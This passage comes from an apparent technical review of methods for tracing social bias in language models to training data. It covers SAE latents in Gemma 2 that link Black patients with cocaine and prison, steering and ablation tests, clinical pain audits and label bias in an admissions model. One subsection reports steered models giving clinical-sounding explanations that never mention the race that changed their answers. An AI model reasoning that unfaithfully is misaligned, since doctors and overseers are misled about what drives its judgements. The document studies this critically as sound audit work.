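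They then searched 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset. Latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion, and a language model that rechecked the comments confirmed most of these links. The links are evidence only about the comments, and they don't show that the comments attack these groups, since a comment objecting to a racial slur could activate both kinds of latent.

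In another case, the researchers followed an association from training text into a model. Tulu-3 is a chatbot built by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a published dataset. In 10,000 examples from that dataset, concepts related to mathematics in the questions occurred with "hope" in the answers, because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The researchers tested Tulu-3 on new questions and found that it had learned the phrase, which it used mainly for problems with several parts and a named character, including some coding problems. Meta's own chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the phrase.

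Because both chatbots started from the same pretrained model, Tulu-3 almost certainly learned the phrase in post-training. Retraining it without the post-training examples that contain the phrase would show whether it did. A stereotype is harder to trace than a fixed phrase because it can take thousands of forms and appears in most large collections of text, so it is hard to find a comparison model that wasn't trained on it.

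### Before and after hospital notes

An older study comes closer to showing that changing the training text changes a social association. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) took SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They tested both versions on sentences such as "this is a 45 yo [gender] with a pmh of diabetes" ("pmh" means past medical history). They measured how likely each version was to fill in male and female words, adjusting for its baseline likelihood of predicting those words.

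The table subtracts the female score from the male one, so positive numbers lean male.

| Topic | Share of men among patients with the topic in their notes | SciBERT | After training on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07 |
| High blood pressure | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
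| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25 | 0.35 |

The difference between male and female scores was statistically significant for two of the eight topics before the extra training on notes, and for seven afterwards. The two versions of the model differ only in this training, so it must have caused the change.

It is less clear what the model learned from the notes. Every topic moved toward men by about 0.6 or more, including mental illness, where 51.6% of the patients were women. This looks more like a general shift toward male words than learning the gender ratio for each illness. Zhang and colleagues also note that the test sentences use vocabulary more typical of clinical notes than of scientific papers, which may have made the retrained model more confident. A sharper test would be to train another copy of SciBERT on the same notes with the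 genders swapped. If the model copies associations from the notes, its preferences should reverse.

A model can cause problems even when it reproduces the notes accurately. High blood pressure is about equally common in men and women, but most of the patients with it in these notes were men. A model that learned this ratio would match one hospital's records but not patients in general.

SciBERT already had biased associations before it was trained on any of the hospital notes. Zhang and colleagues had it complete a note about a patient who "became belligerent and violent". It filled in that the patient was sent to hospital when the note described the patient as white, and to prison when the note described the patient as Black. An auditor who found the same association in the retrained model and compared it only with the hospital notes might blame the wrong text, or find no match and conclude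 that the association did not come from any training text.

### Does ClinicalBERT amplify its training notes?

A model amplifies an association when the association is stronger in its predictions than in its training text. Suppose 60% of the nurses in the training text are women. A model that predicts a nurse is a woman 60% of the time has reproduced the association, one that does so 90% of the time has amplified it, and one that does so 40% of the time has reversed it.

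Soetan argues that ClinicalBERT, another model trained on MIMIC-III, mostly amplifies the bias in its training text. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the notes and measured how the probability of words like "refused", "agreed" and "agitated" changed compared with "white male". Soetan then compared how common each word was in the notes of that racial group and in those of white patients. A result counted as amplification if the model made a word more likely for a group whose notes used it less often, or the reverse. By this rule, the 90% model in the nurse example would count as reflecting its text, and only the 40% model would count as amplifying.

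The main result, that 21 of 32 significant findings disagreed with the notes, is also weak. If each finding were equally likely to agree or disagree, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The paper lists only 17 of the 32 findings. Of the 16 that can be checked using its published word rates, 13 disagree with the notes, which looks more convincing.

But those word rates seem to come from very little text. The rates for Black patients are all consistent with a sample of about 13,000 words, in which "agitated" occurs six times and "agreed" seven times. One fewer occurrence of each would reverse four of the 13 contradictions. Even the doubled rate of "refused" would come from about 20 occurrences. The rates for Asian patients are consistent with a sample of about 2,100 words, in which one occurrence gives a rate of 4.76 per 10,000. The main table gives a higher rate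 of "compliance" for Black patients than for white patients (7.69 against 5.17), while the appendix gives a lower one (6.43 against 8.21).

The comparison has a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Soetan grouped the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, which is stored separately, but ClinicalBERT learned only from the notes. If a note never mentions that the patient is Black, the model has no direct way to connect the word "refused" with the word "Black". The relevant figure is how often "refused" occurs near words for race. Soetan acknowledges that the audit used overall word frequencies instead of frequencies in context.

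The audit also didn't test the model as it was before clinical training. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier clinical versions of BERT started from either Google's original BERT or BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical papers. Running the same 98 sentences on the starting model would show which associations it had before clinical training.

The audit shows that racial descriptions change ClinicalBERT's predictions in ways that simple word counts don't predict, but not that the model generated these associations itself. It therefore gives little support to Soetan's advice that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough. Even if the model did amplify associations in the data, that wouldn't support the advice by itself, because a model that exaggerates a small imbalance may improve a lot when the imbalance is removed.

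Better evidence exists on when models amplify bias in their training data, but it comes from simpler systems. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites experiments in which classifiers amplified bias mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category being predicted. It also reports a lack of studies that measure how an imbalance in the data becomes bias over a language model's whole training process.

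### Following a bias through training

Researchers can narrow down the source of a bias by saving copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and testing each one. Van der Wal (2026), in *Taking a Step Back*, did this with a small, older type of language model trained for 40 passes over about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. After about 30% of the first pass, one number in the model's word embeddings had become the main marker of gender. By the fourth pass, this number alone separated male from female words with about 90% accuracy.

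Gender associations for 54 occupations grew fastest during the first half of the first pass through the training text and levelled off in the last 20 passes. Some of the main patterns also appeared in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The study shows when the bias formed, but not which articles caused it, because it did not vary the training text.

Comparing checkpoints can also separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested four published stages of Olmo 3, a model with open training data. The study looked at arbitrary preferences instead of social groups. When asked for a random popular butterfly, for example, the model kept answering "Monarch". The paper calls a preference deep if it persists when the question is put in different everyday situations, and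 shallow if it does not.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Prompts with a deep preference | Prompts with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After training on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep preferences seem to come from pretraining, while post-training adds mainly shallow ones. If social biases behave the same way, a stereotype that appears under many different wordings is more likely to come from pretraining. This is only a rough guide, because even among the deepest preferences after training on example answers, more than a third differed from the pretrained model's top answer. Vo and colleagues searched the example answers for the source of each preference but could trace only a small fraction to a particular example.

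In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) had Olmo 3 write stories at each stage of its training about invented people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt stated the person's gender, post-training made the stories about men more varied, but had a smaller or insignificant effect on those about women. The example answers used in post-training contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, which Gadhia considers too small a difference to explain the result. But a word count can't rule out the data as the source, because the examples could mention women slightly more often and still describe them in a narrower range of roles.

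The missing experiment is to train the same model on different versions of a corpus. This is expensive with a large model, so *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using small ones instead. It reports that both the small models' corpus and the one used for BERT mention men more than women, and that the models trained on them also show a male bias. Researchers could rebalance the small corpus, retrain, and see whether the bias shrinks, although a large model might respond differently.

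### When the scorer creates the pattern

A biased scorer can make a concept search report a link that isn't in the corpus.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments mention a religion, and 10% of comments are offensive whether or not they mention religion. Then 50 comments are offensive and mention religion, and the NPMI is 0. Now suppose the scorer wrongly marks a fifth of the 450 inoffensive comments that mention religion as offensive. The counts become 140 comments with both concepts and 1,090 offensive comments in total, which gives an NPMI of 0.22. The auditor would report a link between religion and offensive language that comes only from the scorer's errors.

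Jiang, Sun and colleagues check their findings with a second language model, which removes many errors. But both models were trained on large amounts of human writing and may have the same prejudice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between the scorer and a careful human reader.

The filter for trivial pairs can hide a biased association. It discards a pair of concepts if an embedding model places their descriptions close together. An embedding model that has learned a stereotype may place a social group close to the stereotyped trait, and the filter would then discard that pair. Auditors should switch the filter off for pairs that involve a social group.

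A correspondence experiment on the scorer can reveal such errors, and so can human readers who label a random sample from each group without seeing the scores. For some questions, it is enough to count the words near a group's name, which misses a lot but uses no learned associations.

### What closed training data rules out

Developers of most commercial chatbots don't publish their training text. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), which uses an SAE to study a small model trained on a known corpus, describes this as a main obstacle to tracing bias to its source. Open models only partly solve the problem. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, reports difficulty finding good models that had open data and training recipes and also differed in their biases. Part of its analysis used only two base models, and training new ones from scratch was too expensive.

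An auditor of a closed model can show that the model has an association and that public text of the kind probably used to train it has the same association. This makes inheritance plausible, but the developer may have filtered that text out, or added the association later through post-training. The auditor can therefore claim only that the model's behaviour is consistent with inheritance from text of that kind.

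A hospital that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own notes can test whether those notes introduced a biased association. It can run the same test sentences before and after fine-tuning, and repeat the fine-tuning on a version of the notes with the racial descriptions removed or swapped. If an association appears only after fine-tuning and changes with the descriptions, the notes are the source, and the hospital can fix the problem without seeing the developer's data.

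## A clinical model tested for reliance on race

Ahsan and Wallace carried out most stages of an audit on one suspected bias, from finding the latent that links Black patients with cocaine and prison to testing whether ablating it reduces racial gaps. The link is disturbing, but it is much less clear how strongly it affects Gemma 2's answers about real patients.

### Finding a latent that predicts race

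The researchers used two sizes of Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database, for adults who reported their race as white or Black. For each model, an SAE with about 16,000 latents processed the activations from a middle layer, and they kept each latent's highest value in each summary. They then fitted a regression to predict race from these values.

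Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, yet in both models the largest weight went to a latent for references to African-American ethnicity, which the researchers call the Black latent. On its own, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (guessing would give 0.50). If doctors mentioned race equally often for both groups, a latent that responded only to explicit mentions would reach about 0.52. Doctors may mention race more often for Black patients, which would raise the 0.52, but the latent probably responds to other text too.

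The next strongest predictors included dementia and other conditions of old age in the smaller model, and family relationships in the larger one. Black and white patients at one hospital can differ in age, illness and family circumstances, so a latent that predicts race isn't necessarily evidence of prejudice. An auditor has to look at the text that activates the latent to judge whether it is.

### Relabelling latents with clinical text

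Ahsan and Wallace first checked the existing labels on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE latents, and found that several were wrong for hospital notes. One latent in the smaller model was labeled as being about vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in discharge summaries it responded to heart valve replacements and tube changes. Another, labeled as being about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass" and was actually about blood flow and dialysis.

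The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels based on clinical passages and tested whether each label could be used to distinguish activating passages from others. The test included passages with weak and moderate activations, which matters because a label based on the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

An auditor who searched the old labels for surgical concepts would have missed the valve latent, and a search for stigmatising language about patients could fail in the same way.

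### What activates the Black latent

In the smaller model, the latent responded strongly to "Black" and "African-American". It also responded to preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black women in the United States. These associations could be medically accurate. But the latent was also active on passages about cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police.

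The larger model had a similar latent, and so did gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One passage that activated the latent in gpt-oss-20b mentioned that a patient's son was in prison, which has no obvious connection to her race or health.

Ahsan and Wallace give examples of the association but no rates, so it is hard to judge how often cocaine activates the latent or whether alcohol activates it less often. An activation also reflects all the earlier text, so if a note has already described the patient as African-American, the latent may still be active when the model reaches "cocaine". An auditor could check this by giving the model short phrases about different drugs that don't mention a patient.

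### Raising the latent

To test whether the latent affects the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace steered the model with it. They gave the model 500 "brief hospital courses", the sections of discharge summaries that describe what happened during the stay, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, then answer yes or no, then explain.

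For each text, they increased the Black latent r by a fraction α of the largest latent activation:

z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α × z_max

They then rebuilt the model's activations from the edited latents. To choose α, they tried a range of values on 100 other texts and divided the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the output was. This procedure favours values that produce many "yes" answers, so the measured effect is closer to the latent's maximum effect than to its usual one.

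They also repeated the experiment with latents for white patients.

| Result of steering | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "yes" answers, Black latent raised | +51 points | +80 points |
| Outputs that then described the patient as Black | 100% | 78% |
| Change in "yes" answers, white latent raised | −1 point | +9 points |
| Outputs that then described the patient as white | 80% | 100% |

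These effects are very large. In one example, the unedited model wrote that the note didn't mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it wrote that the patient was African American and at risk.

### Explanations that never mention race

In that example, the model's stated reasons for its new answer were the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Ahsan and Wallace searched the reasoning in all the steered outputs for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial". They found none in either model, so the judgement would look clinical to a doctor reading these explanations.

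They conclude that the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it omits a factor that influenced the answer. This conclusion requires race itself to have changed the answer. If steering added a general impression of violence along with race, and the impression alone produced the "yes", the explanation would still be incomplete, but the missing factor would be that impression rather than a racial judgement.

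Karvonen and Marks provide independent support for the conclusion. They found that a model also didn't mention demographics when demographic signals in ordinary résumés changed its hiring decisions. Their test didn't involve steering the model toward a group, so it avoids the problem that steering creates.

### Did steering change only race?

Ahsan and Wallace describe steering as a controlled setting in which they change only the patient's race. But the latent responds to gunshot wounds and arrests as well as to race, so raising it may add some of that content too.

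Suppose the latent's direction has a race component of 0.8 and a violence component of 0.6, and the model's answer about belligerence depends only on violence. Raising the latent by 10 adds 8 units of race, which makes the model write "African American", and 6 units of violence, which makes it answer "yes". An auditor would get the same pattern of results as Ahsan and Wallace, even though race had no effect on the answer.

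The larger model's results contain a small hint of this. If "yes" answers rose by 80 points, the answer must have changed for at least 80% of patients, but only 78% of the outputs described the patient as Black. So in a few cases, steering changed the answer without producing that description.

The white latents are a weak comparison. Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a middle-layer latent that responded only to white as a race, since the candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". They used latents from later layers instead, where fewer steps remain for an edit to affect the answer. The comparison shows that writing "white" in the output doesn't by itself make the model predict belligerence, but it can't separate the effect of the Black latent's racial content from that of its violent content.

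A better comparison would be a latent for arrests or drug use that has no racial content. If raising it by the same amount also produced many more "yes" answers, violence would be the more likely explanation. A simpler test would be to describe the same 500 patients as African-American or white in the text, without changing the activations.

The mixture itself could plausibly cause racial bias. If the word "African-American" in a real note activates a direction that also represents violence, mentioning the patient's race would also introduce an association with violence. The steering result shows that this direction can change the model's answer, but ordinary notes may activate it too weakly to matter. An auditor could test this by ablating the latent in notes that mention race and checking whether predictions of belligerence fall.

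### Ablation with invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace did use ablation on other tasks, starting with the patient histories Gemma 2 had invented, which were mostly about Black patients. For three conditions, they compared ablating the Black latent with instructing the model to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the latent ablated |
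|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation reduced the share by about 34 points on average, nearly twice as much as the instruction did. This is good evidence that the latent helps determine the race of an invented patient.

The test also favoured ablation, because the researchers picked conditions that strongly activate the latent. Some of the change could come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which an auditor could measure by running the SAE without ablating anything.

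A lower percentage is not always better. High blood pressure in pregnancy and fibroids are more common in Black women, so accurate histories for these conditions should feature a higher proportion of Black patients than the general population does.

### Ablation with realistic cases

The second set of tasks was closer to how a hospital might use a model. In three of them, the model read a brief hospital course and judged whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, high blood pressure in pregnancy, or fibroids. Ahsan and Wallace removed texts that made the answer obvious, such as those containing the phrase "cocaine abuse". They then made two versions of each remaining text by inserting the patient's race, as in a correspondence experiment.

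The fourth task used Q-Pain, a set of short cases in which a model decides whether to give a patient pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace used only cases in which the patient should receive it, so any difference by race is hard to defend. The risk questions are less clear-cut, because some of the conditions are more common in Black patients. Ahsan and Wallace argue that population rates still shouldn't matter, because the model is asked what evidence the patient's own history contains.

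To measure bias, they used the logit difference. Before a model writes a word, it gives every possible word a raw score called a logit. Subtracting the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" gives 0 when the two are equally likely and a positive number when the model prefers "Yes". The racial gap is the logit difference for the Black version of a case minus that for the white version:

gap = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] for Black − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] for white

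If a model gives a 50% probability of "Yes" for a white patient, a gap of 0.15 raises the probability for the Black version of that patient to about 54%, and a gap of 0.51 raises it to about 62%. The researchers then ablated every latent they could identify as being about race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

| Task | Model | Cases | Racial gap before | Change in logit difference after ablation | Reduction in racial gap |
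|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | 0.15 | 0.8% | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 229 | 0.18 | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | 0.17 | 0.01% | None |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | 0.51 | 2.9% | 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | 0.3% | None |

All five gaps were statistically significant before ablation. On pain medication, the smaller model slightly favoured Black patients, while the larger one slightly favoured white patients.

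Ablation had little effect. It changed the logit difference by at most 2.9%, or 3.0% when the researchers ablated race latents in five layers at once. But this percentage is a poor measure of whether ablation removed bias. If the logit difference were 4.00 for the Black version of a case and 3.82 for the white version, a perfect repair could set both to 3.91, which would change each by only about 2%. The last column is more informative. Ablation removed about a sixth of the gap between the two versions for high blood pressure, a tenth for fibroids, and none for the other three conditions.

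Simply telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model considerably more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients. Ahsan says in Northeastern Global News' *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* that asking for an unbiased answer raises the chance of getting one but doesn't guarantee it. A hospital that relies on such an instruction would have to test it separately for every task.

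### Why ablation may have failed

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model represents race in a few latents when the task is simple, but across many latents, mixed with clinical concepts, when the task is realistic. When the model invents a patient from a single condition, one latent can strongly influence the patient's race. A hospital course of several hundred words contains many details that correlate with race, and the model may represent some information about race through latents for diseases, medications or family circumstances.

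If so, an auditor who ablates only the obvious race latents will leave the bias in place, but ablating the clinical latents too will remove information the model needs. The labels also become less useful, because the auditor has to work out whether a latent named for a disease is partly a proxy for race.

This account is plausible but untested. The SAE may have missed some of the racial information in the activations, or the inserted word "African-American" may have already affected the model's representations of other words before the ablated layers. An auditor could check whether racial information remains by training a probe to predict the inserted race after ablation. If the probe succeeded, the auditor could then look for where that information survived.

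The weak results also matter for how hospitals might use the method. In the Northeastern interview, Ahsan says that when a race latent activates, it indicates that race is "being factored in and it's informing the output". Activation alone supports the claim that race is being factored in, but not that it's informing the output. In the realistic tasks, no single race latent changed the logit difference by more than about 0.07, so a warning based on activation could often alert a doctor to a patient's race when race had almost no effect on the answer.

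### Race inside other models

An earlier experiment somewhat supports the idea that race is harder to isolate than gender. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers took the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them while OLMo-7B, an open model, was writing about a patient with multiple sclerosis.

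Without patching, 94% of the invented patients with multiple sclerosis were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. Patching a single layer at twice the normal strength or more made every patient male. Patching in the activations for "prostate" had the same effect, even though that prompt never mentioned gender. Ahsan and colleagues also report that gender was highly localised in three open models.

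Changing race took more effort and worked less well. Both early and middle layers affected it, and the researchers got the best results by patching several neighbouring layers at once.

They then patched race into 1,000 hospital courses of women with anxiety and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo answered yes 8.25 percentage points more often when they patched in Black than when they patched in white. When they stated race in the prompt instead, the gap was 4.3 points. The gap between women and men was almost the same, at 3.5 points with patching and 3.6 with prompting.

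The larger racial gap under patching could mean that the model is more careful when a prompt states race openly. It could also mean that the patched activations carry more than race, as with the Black latent. The evidence is too weak to tell which explanation is right, because the patched result varied by about 5.8 points either way across four wordings of the question, and the comparison used only one wording. Still, both methods found a gap in the same direction, so patching probably didn't create the whole effect.

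*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) looked at how models represent indirect signs of race. It used MIMIC-III sentences in which annotators had marked both explicit mentions, such as "AA female", and indirect ones, such as a need for an interpreter. In three open models, probes trained on explicit mentions pointed to words such as "African" and "Asian", while those trained on indirect mentions pointed to places such as Haiti, Vietnam and Russia. The two kinds of information overlapped only partly, so ablating a latent for "African-American" could leave the model with many other signs of a patient's background.

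Those signs can also mislead a model. When Hu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer race from indirect mentions alone, it classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons (individual units of the network) linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of such errors. This figure overstates how well the edit works, because the model had only three possible answers and the researchers applied the edit to cases where they already knew which answer was wrong. The same edit might turn correct "Asian" answers into errors. The researchers also did not test whether these neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment.

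### Large tests that vary the patient's background

Researchers have also changed patients' backgrounds on a much larger scale without looking inside the models. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models were more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income ones.

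*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models in the same test recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. The clinical details were identical, so the labels caused these differences. Bias also appears in models from outside the United States. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women.

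A more recent study, Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found almost no evidence of bias. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six pain cases of their own, and tested most of the models on 50 cases from Q-Pain as well. Each case appeared with eight identities, combining four races and two sexes, either stated in the text or signalled through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for the number of tests.

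On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The few differences that were significant within a single model all favoured Black patients. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

Because models' answers are somewhat random, Young and Matthews also measured how often an answer changed, for example from yes to no, when they repeated an identical prompt. In most of their comparisons, changing the patient's identity altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did.

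Many earlier audits lack this baseline. Young and Matthews cite one study in which demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions, and another in which rerunning an unchanged prompt changed 2.5% to 23.7% of a clinical system's actions, depending on the model. The two studies used different tasks, but because the first had no baseline, its 20.3% could be mostly random variation.

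The choice of names can also create false findings. In the tests on their own cases, Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, and it nearly disappeared with the other, Todd Walsh. Ahsan and Wallace's pain cases also paired patients with different names, so some of the small gaps they found could have the same cause.

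#### Why the results differ

The two large tests don't contradict each other. Omar and colleagues asked about emergency care as a whole and included labels for income, housing and sexuality. Young and Matthews asked short questions about pain. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered opioids to the white male patient at least 95% of the time. The rate could hardly be higher for another group, so a bias in that group's favour would be hard to detect. Young and Matthews also used newer models, and they suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave acceptably may have removed the most direct form of this bias, though they didn't test that.

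The measure also matters. Ahsan and Wallace found significant gaps in logit differences on Q-Pain, while Young and Matthews counted final answers. If a model's logit difference is 4.0, it answers "Yes" about 98.2% of the time. Lowering the difference by 0.20 reduces that to 97.8%, which would change fewer than one answer in 200. Logits can therefore be used to detect small preferences that rarely change the final answer. Some of these preferences would never affect a patient, but others could matter when the model is close to undecided.

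Finally, a result applies only to the system tested, so a hospital can't rely on someone else's audit of a model with the same name. The white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's. Even the same Gemma 3 model recommended the higher dose about 24 percentage points more often when Young and Matthews ran it through a commercial service at higher numerical precision instead of on their own computer. The software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause.

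### What latents add to tests of outputs

A correspondence experiment is a more direct test than an SAE of whether a patient's stated race changes a model's answer. The best evidence of racial bias in Gemma 2 on realistic tasks came from Ahsan and Wallace's edits to the text.

The latents are more useful for deciding what to test next. Looking at the Black latent could lead an auditor to test the effect of mentioning that a patient's son is in prison, which an auditor who changes only race might never think to do. Young and Matthews describe a study of emergency triage in which a psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Several of these stigmatising details resemble the text that activates the Black latent. If they appear more often in Black patients' notes, a model could give Black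 patients worse care even though changing the stated race has no effect.

Race could also matter only in combination with such details. An auditor can test for this by making four versions of each note. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of patients a model predicts will become belligerent.

| | No mention of prison | A relative is in prison | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
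| Black patient | 11% | 27% | 16 points |

A standard test on notes that don't mention prison would show a racial gap of one point, which an auditor might reasonably ignore. With the sentence about prison added, the gap is nine points. This finding would come entirely from the model's answers to ordinary text, so it would hold even if the latent's label was inaccurate or steering had changed something besides race.

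## An admissions model tested with black-box and readable features

Ahsan and Wallace looked for inherited bias in Gemma 2, while Isley and colleagues studied label bias, which a model learns from past human judgements. Label bias is hard to study because nobody knows what scores an unbiased reviewer would have given. The team therefore added a known amount of bias to real admissions scores and measured how much of it reached models that used black-box embeddings and how much reached models that used named features.

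### Adding bias to real scores

The 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy came from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Admissions officers scored each application from 4 to 20, and most received between 10 and 17. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) studies what appears to be the same programme, where the score combines ratings for academics, leadership, service and receptiveness.

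Isley and colleagues treated the officers' scores as the true scores. They created a biased set by raising each man's score and lowering each woman's by about b points, with the exact amount varying randomly between applicants. With b = 1, this shifts the average gap by two points in men's favor. They tried values of b from 0 to 2.5.

The researchers trained the first models to predict the biased scores from embeddings. The inputs left out gender and other demographic fields, which a real programme probably couldn't legally use. They then ran a correspondence experiment to measure bias_T, the average score for the male versions of the applications minus the average for the female versions.

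To make the two versions, a small GPT-5 model marked signs of the applicant's gender in the résumés, essays and letters and supplied male, female and neutral alternatives. A second model looked for signs the first had missed. The changes covered pronouns, titles, family roles and memberships. For example, a sorority became a fraternity. Each new name came from a past applicant from the same country whose gender matched the version.

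### How label bias passes into a model

In training, a model sees an application's embedding and its biased score, but not who received a bonus. Its best prediction is the fair score plus the bonus that applicants with such an embedding get on average. If the embedding implies a probability π that the applicant is a man, that expected bonus is

b × π − b × (1 − π) = b × (2π − 1)

For example, an application might have π = 0.96 in its male version and π = 0.05 in its female version. With b = 1, the model adds 0.92 points to the male version and subtracts 0.90 from the female one, a difference of 1.82 points. If the embedding contained no information about gender, π and the bonus would be the same for both versions.

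Averaging over all applications gives the paper's first result:

bias_T(ν) = bias_T(μ) + 2b × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))]

Here μ is an ideal model of the original scores and ν is an ideal model of the biased ones. The bias of ν equals the baseline bias of μ plus the product of the gap added to the labels (2b) and how strongly the representation reveals gender.

Isley and colleagues estimated that last factor at 0.912 for the embeddings, close to its maximum of 1. The baseline bias was −0.67, so a model of the original scores favoured the female versions. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 2 × 0.912 = 1.15 points in favour of men.

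| b | Average gap added to the labels | Bias of the embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 3.89 |

The measured biases matched the formula almost perfectly. When the researchers selected the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, the share of women in the selected group fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. The group's average true score also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

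At b = 0.37, the baseline bias and the label bias cancel out, so a correspondence experiment would find no bias, even though the model had learned from its labels to favour men.

### Bias from fair labels

The baseline of −0.67 needs explaining, because nobody had yet added any bias to those scores. The paper's second result, which applies to linear models, is

bias_T(h) = s · α

The vector s contains the average change in each number of the representation when an application switches from female to male, and the vector α contains the model's weight for each number. A number therefore contributes to the bias if it changes with apparent gender and the model uses it to predict the score. This can happen when officers favour one gender or when the representation lacks something relevant that is more common in one gender.

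In an invented example, half of the applicants are women, and officers fairly give 14 points to anyone with public service experience and 12 to anyone without it. Sixty percent of the women have this experience, compared with 30% of the men, so women average 13.2 points and men 12.6. If a representation reveals gender but contains nothing about public service, the best possible model predicts 13.2 for every woman and 12.6 for every man, which gives a bias of −0.6 even though every label is fair. If the representation also included public service, the model would predict 14 or 12, and gender would not improve its predictions.

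Isley and colleagues think something similar happened with the embeddings. When they combined the embeddings with their 396 named features, the baseline bias almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the embeddings had missed relevant information. If officers had just added points for women, the combined model would have learned to do the same, because it could still detect gender.

They also suggest that the officers' decisions were not biased, which is harder to establish. Officers might undervalue a kind of experience that women have more often. The model would then learn to give that experience too little weight, and switching the applicant's gender would not reveal the problem.

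#### A second explanation for Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014, Amazon began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, as Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is label bias, because the tool learned from Amazon's past hiring.

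Isley and colleagues point out that missing features could have had the same effect. If the tool couldn't detect some of the skills that Amazon hired for, and those skills were more common among the male applicants in its data, the word "women's" would have helped it predict who lacked them. This would fit a report in Arab News (2018) that Amazon ended the project when the tool was returning results almost at random, as one might expect if it had too little relevant information. But the tool could also have had biased labels. The new explanation isn't based on new evidence about Amazon, and in an earlier draft, Isley and colleagues used the tool as an example of label bias.

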